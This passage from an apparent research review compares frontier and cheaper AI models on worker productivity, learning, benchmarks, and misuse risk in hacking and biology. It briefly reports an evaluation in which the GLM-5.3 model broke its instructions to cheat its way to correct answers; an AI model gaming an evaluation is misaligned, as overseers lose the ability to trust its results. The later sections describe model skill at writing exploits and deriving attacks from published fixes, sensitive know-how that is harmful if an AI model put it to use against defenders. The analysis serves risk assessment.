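This matters most for the agentic tasks in the office trial. For example, managers had to build a project timetable in a spreadsheet, and consultants had to find figures in two long reports by the International Monetary Fund. Access to AI raised total earnings by only $0.34 per minute on these tasks, against $1.58 on the analytical ones. Each year of model progress also seemed to save less time on agentic tasks, at 4.8 per cent against 10.7 per cent on analytical ones. But when Merali adjusted for the workers' backgrounds, the yearly saving was about 10 per cent for both kinds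 of task, and the estimate for agentic tasks was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In Merali's trial, the chatbot could tell a manager what to put in the timetable, but she still had to build it, which a current agent can do for her. Models have improved most at agentic work since the trial, so Merali's figures probably understate what a new model adds there. They may also overstate the role of the user, who has fewer chances to spoil a strong answer when the model produces a finished file. If she checks the file carefully, though, her judgement may again limit the quality of the result.

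### Smaller trials of stronger and weaker models

Two smaller trials suggest that improving a model helps users less once it is already reasonably good. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, mostly students, work on coding tasks for up to 35 minutes, either without AI or with one of seven models. People without AI took 400 seconds per task. The weakest models, with 7 billion parameters, added 10 seconds, while a larger model from the same family saved 64 seconds and GPT-3.5 saved 78.

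These savings did not rise as much as the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85 per cent higher than the chat version of the larger model from the weaker family, but programmers who used it were only about 8 per cent faster, a difference that chance could explain. Programmers who used the newer GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those who used GPT-3.5, although the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, so its members were not randomly assigned. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, too few to detect a modest gain.

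In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered nine questions about an aircraft manual of more than 400 pages. They could read the manual themselves or ask a small, medium or large version of Meta's Llama 3, without knowing which one they had. People with the small version did clearly worse than those with the medium or large version, who did about equally well. Given the original questions directly, the large model did better than the medium one, but people closed that gap by rephrasing their questions, breaking them into parts or finding a relevant passage themselves. So people can make up for a weaker model, and they can also fail to benefit from a stronger one. However, even the large model was far from the 2026 frontier, and looking up facts in a manual is fairly easy.

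### Developers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days

A search of preprints found no randomised trial from 2026 that compared generations of frontier models in coding or office work. The closest substitute is Hua's study of the US government order that took Fable 5 away from every customer in June. The developers weren't randomly assigned to lose the model, but they didn't choose when they lost it. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Most of the first group's labelled work moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro.

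The share of finished code changes that developers merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available, and the plausible range ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher. Hua also looked at developers who upgraded to other new Claude models in 2026. Their merge rate didn't rise, and they merged 2.4 per cent more changes per week than developers who did not upgrade, with a plausible range from 4.9 per cent fewer to 10.2 per cent more.

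The merge rate had little room to improve, because developers already merged about 95 per cent of their changes around the time of the upgrades. In a sample from the Fable 5 study, the developer who wrote a change also merged it 95 per cent of the time, usually with no recorded approval from anyone else, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. Fable 5 could have saved an hour of corrections on each change without altering the merge rate. The weekly count might reveal such savings, but its range is wide enough to include a gain of 8 per cent. That is Merali's figure for a whole year of progress, and most of these upgrades came only months apart, so Hua's results don't contradict Merali's.

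Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI jobs that the older model can already do, which supports the view that older models are good enough for everyday coding. The typical change in Hua's sample was only about 110 lines, so this may not hold for large projects such as the one at Stripe, where Fable 5 did in a day what would have taken a team more than two months. The developers named Fable 5 on 82 per cent of their labelled changes in its first three days, but on only 27 per cent in the two weeks after it returned. Some of them may not have missed it much, but a large part of the drop comes from one developer whose label left out the model's name.

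*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) similarly found that, after each of three Claude releases, developers at one large company who used AI did not improve significantly more than those who didn't use it. But by the last release, only 36 developers still had any month without AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

### What students still know without AI

Finishing an assignment faster does a student little good if she learns less from it, so researchers have to test people again after taking the AI away. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which sessions allowed AI. Students who used AI used ChatGPT almost exclusively, through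 a GPT-4o account that the researchers provided.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent, on a test taken straight afterwards without AI. More of them had broken the rules on that test, which may explain about a fifth of their lead. On a second test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were 3.9 points ahead, a gap that chance would produce about 7 per cent of the time.

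The lasting gain seems to depend on how students use the model. Those who asked it for explanations still had higher test scores a week later. Those who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays at first, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Fewer than ten students used it this second way, so the result would be weak by itself, but other experiments had similar results. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes found, steering learners towards explanations or their own effort raised their later scores.

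Two further trials found no lasting benefit. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it solved fewer problems and gave up more readily than those who hadn't. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board game players with AI help ended the assisted round with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for those without it. In later rounds without help, the two groups did about equally well.

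All these trials compare AI with no AI. We found no trial that gave learners models of different strength and then tested them without help. The fraction trial doesn't show that GPT-5 teaches worse than GPT-4o, because the tasks differed and the assistant in the fraction trial could give learners the answers.

A better AI model could increase or reduce how much students learn. Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a theoretical model in which a student divides her effort between research and writing. AI makes her research more productive by explaining things, but it can also write the essay for her, and she lets it when its essay is good enough compared with what she would write. A stronger AI model may explain gene editing better, but it also writes a better essay, which gives her more reason not to write her own. The gains at Middlebury came from GPT-4o, an old model that today's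 cheap ones outperform, so a student without the newest models could still get that much help.

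## Which everyday tasks separate the newest models from cheaper ones

Trials with people are slow and expensive, which is probably one reason so few compare models. Running the models alone costs much less, so researchers can test many of them on the same thousands of tasks. Such tests leave out the person who briefs the model and edits its work, and Merali's office workers edited strong and weak drafts into equally good answers. The tests measure what a model can produce, which may be more than the accountant would get from it, but they can show which of her tasks a better model does better.

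### The gap is widest on tasks of middling difficulty

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 published tests, in fields such as software, web research and finance. Three of the models counted as frontier models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), and the other five were cheaper. Each model tried every task three times in each of two harnesses (software that lets a model run commands and use files).

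The researchers defined a task's difficulty as one minus its average score across all models and harnesses, so a task with an average score of 80 per cent has a difficulty of 0.2. The frontier models' lead over the others was largest at difficulties between 0.3 and 0.7, and only slight on the easiest and hardest tasks.

Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If all eight models average 95 per cent on a task and the three frontier models always get it right, the other five must average 92 per cent, so the gap can't exceed eight points. The gap could reach 80 points at an average of 50 per cent, but only 13 at an average of 5 per cent. These are only upper limits, and the frontier models would have had no lead on the tasks of middling difficulty if they had failed them as often as the cheaper models did.

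The hardest tasks also include some that no model could pass. When people checked the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. One required exact wording that wasn't in its instructions. A better model scores no higher on such tasks, so these scores may understate its advantage on very hard work.

Difficulty in this sense depends on the models as well as the task. As models improve, a task moves from the hardest group through the middle, where the newest model helps most, to the easiest, where almost any model will do. Tagging receipts is probably in the easiest group by now. The accountant can find her own tasks in the middle group by looking for jobs that her cheap model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Only 22 per cent of the test tasks had a difficulty below 0.1, but people who write tests tend to leave out jobs that every model can do, so easy tasks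 may make up a larger share of her work.

On those easiest tasks, the frontier models used only 42 per cent as many tokens as the weaker models, which misread instructions, repeated the same tool calls and checked their answers more than they needed to. This supports Goedecke's point that a stronger model may need fewer tokens, but the frontier models still cost two to three times as much per attempt. The difference was at most 37 cents per attempt, which pays for 22 seconds of the accountant's time at $60 an hour.

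The gap between the best and worst models was also about five times the gap between harnesses. This is some evidence against Raffel's view that a weaker model with the right tools would often do as well, though the study compared only four harnesses, none tailored to a particular job.

Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index from the same pool, choosing 82 tasks that leading models mostly failed and that people had checked for faults. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, solved 23 of them for $178. GLM 5.2, the best open-weight model, solved eight for $52 in its better harness. GPT-5.5 therefore solved nearly three times as many tasks at a similar cost per solved task ($7.74, compared with $6.50 for GLM 5.2).

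### How small errors compound

Accenture warns that errors compound over a long chain of steps, which helps explain why a small difference in reliability can matter so much. The table compares a strong model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time with a cheap one at 95 per cent, assuming that one uncorrected error spoils the whole job. Over 20 steps, the strong model has an 82 per cent chance of finishing the job, while the cheap model has a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20).

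| Steps in the task | Strong model finishes | Cheap model finishes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 46 |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 36 |
| 300 | 5% | 0% | 5 |

The gap grows until the task has about 40 steps and then shrinks, because both models fail at very long tasks. Shi and colleagues found the same rise and fall, and errors adding up over many steps may be one of the causes. The strong model in this example has the same skills as the cheap one and is only more reliable, but that makes it more than twice as likely to finish a 20-step job.

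Checking the work along the way narrows the gap. If the agent or its user corrects half the errors, the chances of finishing 20 steps rise to 90 and 60 per cent, and the gap falls from 46 points to 30.

Tests of multi-step work do show large differences between models. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 requests that required several connected programs, such as a file store, a database and a search engine. The requests never named the right tools, so the model had to pick them from a longer list. Reference solutions averaged 9.8 steps. Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2 per cent of the tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.1 passed 75.6 per cent, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 40.2 per cent.

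If every step had to succeed, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 98, 97 and 91 per cent per step, and the three models would finish 67, 57 and 16 per cent of 20-step tasks. The calculation is rough because many failures did not come from a mistake at a single step. Haiku 4.5 never used a tool in about a quarter of its failures. Several stronger models often stopped before they had gathered enough information, which accounted for 41 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures but 4 per cent of the newer GPT-5.5's. Models can therefore become more reliable by working for longer as well as by making fewer mistakes.

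### What written instructions can do for a cheap model

Another way to make a cheap model more reliable is to tell it exactly how to do the job. Developers call a reusable set of such instructions a skill. It is a folder containing a text file that sets out the steps to follow, the tools to use, the rules for names and formats, and what to avoid. The folder often contains supporting files too.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 1,000 tasks, with and without the relevant skill. AI agents wrote the tasks based on about 500 published skills. An AI judge gave each result one mark for achieving the goal and another for following the skill's conventions, and the overall score is the average of the two.

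| | GLM 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal, without and with the skill | 90.3 → 97.2 | 93.3 → 97.5 |
| Following the conventions | 51.2 → 85.0 | 59.8 → 88.0 |
| Overall score | 70.7 → 91.1 | 76.6 → 92.7 |
| Cost per task with the skill | $0.89 | $3.26 |

With the skill's instructions, the open-weight GLM 5.1 came within 1.6 points of Opus 4.8 at little more than a quarter of the cost. But most of the improvement came from following conventions. A large improvement there was almost inevitable, because the marking scheme came from the skill, and a model without it was marked on conventions it hadn't been given. Both models already scored above 90 for achieving the goal without the skill. These were mostly easy tasks in Harbor's terms, where a frontier model has little room to do better.

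Cheap models also differ in how well they use instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7 points and reached 84.1 at 11 cents a task, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points and reached 76.1. In real use the results might be worse, because the researchers told each model that the skill was relevant, and a model working alone might not select it. (The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills and so has an interest in showing that they work.)

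Someone who knows the job has to write the instructions. The skills in this study came from about 100 organisations, including Google and Shopify. The accountant would have to write her own for her month-end accounts, with the order of the steps, the code for each type of expense and the discrepancies the model should report to her. If this took two hours, saving $2.37 per job by using GLM 5.1 instead of Opus 4.8 would cover the cost of her time after 51 jobs. But Opus also gains 16 points from a skill, so the instructions might be worth writing whichever model she used. Skills helped most when they described a definite procedure, such as converting media files, and less when they gave general advice. They would help little with a client's unusual question, which has no set procedure.

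### Drafting documents

The most useful current test of drafting is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers documents, spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the finished work without being told who or what had produced it. Two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so the ranking depends partly on taste.

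The newest results come from Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another on these tasks. The firm has used a panel of three frontier models as judges since June, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, which suggests that AI judges can be nearly as consistent as people, though Artificial Analysis uses different judges.

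Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,830. The margins of error are about 26 points each, so these three are too close to rank reliably. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese developer's cheaper line, scored 1,746. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5.2's work to DeepSeek's about 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

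How long a model works matters almost as much as which model it is. At its second-highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 scored 1,753, about the same as DeepSeek's model at maximum effort. No OpenAI model was among the top 15, perhaps partly because OpenAI's models do less work on each task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

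GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, so the gap between the newest models and cheaper ones is probably even smaller on a short client letter. The main uncertainty is how the models compare on vague requests. GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. If a vague request hurts cheaper models' work more than frontier models' work, GDPval understates what an accountant would gain from the newest model when she writes a one-line prompt.

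### Writing code

Older coding tests count a change as correct if it passes automated checks. In FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, the change must also be good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They judge whether the change works, whether it sticks to what the task required, the style of its code and the quality of its tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that a change must not break other parts of the program.

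Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in its comparison. This is far below the 95 per cent of changes that Hua's developers merged, but most of those were small changes that the developers approved themselves. On hard problems, even the best model falls well short of a maintainer's standard, so better models could still add a lot.

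On more ordinary programming, a cheaper model can come very close to the newest ones. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in about 57 (90 per cent). That difference could easily be chance. All 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, compared with $146 with its predecessor, Fable 5.

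The differences are much larger when the task requires judgement. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent must navigate unfamiliar software, choose a design and notice when working code still shouldn't be released. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7 per cent. But Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's most expensive line, scored only 32.2 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1 per cent, slightly below Kimi. Developers who do this kind of work have good reason to choose a model carefully, but they can't rely on price as a guide.

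### Factual questions for study

A student who asks a factual question wants a correct answer or, failing that, an admission that the model doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November. Astra is therefore far more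 likely than Argon to make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

However, a model with a low rate may still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8 per cent, lower than almost every other model's. The table combines the three reported rates with invented levels of knowledge to show what a student might get from asking 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of its answers that are wrong |
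|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses 59% of the time | 80 | 12 | 8 | 13% |
| Knows less, guesses 4% of the time | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |
| Knows little, guesses 8% of the time | 10 | 7 | 83 | 42% |

The first model gives the student 20 more right answers than the second, but also about ten more wrong ones, which look just like the right ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true for a student revising alone, who would learn the false fact and repeat it in the exam. The first model is more useful for someone who checks every answer in a textbook.

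Claude Fable 5.2 resembles the first model. It had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21 per cent it didn't get right. Leaked questions probably don't explain these rankings, because models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

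Newer models can also be more reliable than the ones they replace. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that the company changed these figures to 2 and 9.4 per cent within hours and later changed them again. Astra did better in both sets of figures, but figures that change this much are a weak basis for choosing a model. They also can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, which is a different test.

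### Business work on a computer

Much office work consists of moving between programs, such as copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet and saving the result in the right folder. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do this when they see the screen and use a mouse and keyboard. The table shows how two of the models scored on selected tasks from OSWorld, a standard test, and OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. The scores include partial credit.

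| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 91.6% at $0.11 per task | 91.6% at $0.71 per task |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 59.9% at $2.91 per task | 75.0% at $7.39 per task |

On the shorter tasks, the cheaper model did equally well for less than a sixth of the cost. On the longer ones, GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points higher and cost $4.48 more per task. If those points are tasks the cheaper model would have failed, GPT-6 Astra is worth the extra money when a failure costs more than about $30, or half an hour of the accountant's time. An advantage only on longer tasks fits both the rise in Harbor's results and the way errors compound over many steps. Errors should compound in the same way in other long technical jobs, including hacking, where the newest models seem to have gained most.

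Changing the effort setting affected scores even more than changing the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 at low effort and 59.9 per cent at medium, but high effort added almost nothing further. On the original OSWorld, medium effort doubled the cost without raising the score. These results support Alamo's advice to raise the effort setting before switching to a more expensive model, at least for long tasks.

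For reports and presentations, the most expensive model isn't clearly the best. In AA-Briefcase, a private test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,796. Anthropic sells both for less than Fable.

Long documents separate the models more clearly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.5, the flagship released 11 weeks earlier at five times the price per token. By OpenAI's own figures, Luna scored higher on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. But on a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 per cent. Luna might therefore write the accountant's letters as well as GPT-5.5 does, but be much more likely to miss a clause deep in a client's 300-page contract. The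 accountant might not notice the omission, because a summary can read well without the clause.

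## How much the newest models add to misuse risk

Breaking into a company's network is a long technical job, so the gains in reliability that help an accountant with a 20-step task could help a criminal too. Those gains lead to more harm only if several conditions are met. Somebody has to want to do harm and try. The model has to give that person help they couldn't get from a search engine or an older model. The attacker then has to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as a lack of materials or the victim's defences. Finally, the attack has to do damage before anyone stops it.

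Because all of these conditions have to hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages and a criminal has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each, so about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90 per cent raises the total to about 6 per cent, while a model that does the same at all five raises it to 59 per cent. Saxe similarly argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but that agents that help with many tasks could transform it. An obstacle the model doesn't help with still limits the total. If one stage requires a dangerous material that only 1 per cent of people manage to get, perfect help with the other four can't push the total above 1 per cent.

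A test score usually measures only whether a model can do a certain task by itself, not how many people would try to misuse it or what else would stop them. The score can also be wrong about what the model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which a Chinese model broke the instructions to get some of its right answers.

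### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found good support for the claim about exploits, but not for the one about finding flaws.

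For exploits, the reviewers combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Steady progress would have produced a model like it in about November instead of April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

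Early reports put the two models much closer together. In May, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos in three. But Epoch AI points out that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten runs, and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as six to two about 17 per cent of the time, so the index is better evidence of Mythos's lead than this simulation.

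In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues instead that the jump to Mythos is on trend once you allow for the time that had passed and for Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. The cause of the jump matters for forecasting the next model, but it doesn't change how much Mythos helps an attacker.

Skill at hacking also doesn't simply follow skill at office work. Epoch AI's review lists developers' own results on a test of complete attacks, in which Mythos 5 scored 36.7 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6. Meta's Muse Spark scored zero, although it passed 82 per cent of the multi-step requests in MCP-Atlas. A model can do everyday agentic tasks very well and still fail at a full attack, which removes some of the tension in the combined argument for restriction.

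### What smaller models can find

Some evidence suggests that the newest models are very good at finding software flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

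But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

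AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, many defenders could search in parallel at low cost. But recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw. A small model that spots the flaw but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound functions gives the maintainer about 200 false alarms to check. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms, because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

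Good software around a weaker model may achieve something similar. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports AISLE's claim that its system already outperforms Mythos in several tests, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

Defenders mostly need to find flaws and judge which ones matter, while attackers also need working exploits. If Epoch AI is right, the newest models have improved most at developing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders also benefit from this improvement. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first.

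### Gains on the hardest tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect newer models to help attackers. The study ran up to 12 models with far more inference compute (the computation a model may use while it works on a task) than most tests allow. The hacking part covered ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each had five attempts at 71 challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

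The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. Newer generations had more tasks within reach in every field tested, and in hacking the gains were mostly on harder tasks. All ten models were still improving when they hit the 50-million-token limit, so even this test understates what they can do. On a set of difficult health questions, by contrast, a far larger token budget than usual raised the score by only 0.3 points.

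This fits the view that the newest models add most where tasks are long and hard, but the pattern isn't specific to crime. In advanced mathematics and technical work at a computer's command line, the gains also came mainly on harder tasks. Restricting the whole model would therefore deprive mathematicians and engineers, as well as hackers, of the largest gains.

The models found out immediately whether each attempt had succeeded, which is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually knows whether they got in. Even a petty criminal could afford the large token budgets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test with a small budget can therefore make a model look safe to release when a patient user could get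 much more out of it.

### How soon open-weight models catch up at hacking

How much of this help counts as marginal risk depends on how far free, open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on the hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Closed models had passed that score by April, when GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165, up from GPT-5.4's 157 in March. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

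Epoch AI measures its gap of six to seven months from the closed models' release to the date of the estimate. AISI measures from the closed model's release to the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its gap would be four to five months by AISI's method. The table uses AISI's method for the main results.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Time between releases |
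|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, newer simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

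The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). This result is the most striking because Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to vetted users when it launched in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation. The gap between closed and downloadable models was six to ten months through most of 2025. It is now narrower, but AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since July.

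A model's general score poorly predicts its place in this table. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier on general tests at its launch. But when the US standards agency NIST tested it on 41 exploit tasks, it never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. So for some months in 2026, someone with a free model could do nearly everything an office worker did with a frontier model but couldn't write the most dangerous exploits.

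That advantage had probably shrunk by the autumn. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, and the model worked backwards from the fix to the flaw. This complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Until users install a published fix, it can help attackers find and exploit the flaw, so a defender who repairs 1,000 flaws quickly but distributes the repairs slowly may create new openings.

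In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. He wrote this in June, just after the intelligence agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. His conclusion is right about any ability that a free model already has, but it doesn't cover the newest closed models, which were still 11 points ahead on Epoch AI's index in October.

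Open-weight models also help defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued at GLM-5.3's launch that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the partners of a few closed developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept that defenders can benefit but think the model's weak safeguards greatly increase what criminals can do.

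All of these tests leave out most of what protects a real company. AISI's original simulations had no security staff watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Quinn reports in an article on Mythos Preview that AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But a small clinic with an old server resembles those simulations more than a bank does, and is probably at greater risk. The newer simulations have stronger protections, which makes the December result more worrying.

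### Novices in a biology laboratory

A hacking test can reproduce most of an attack on a computer, but making a biological weapon takes physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with that work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

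The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the misuse filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

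That interval is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn almost any beginner into a capable virologist, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could still be serious if many people tried.

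The secondary results point to a modest benefit:

- In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Chance would produce a lead this large about 6 per cent of the time.
- The AI group finished that task about six days sooner.
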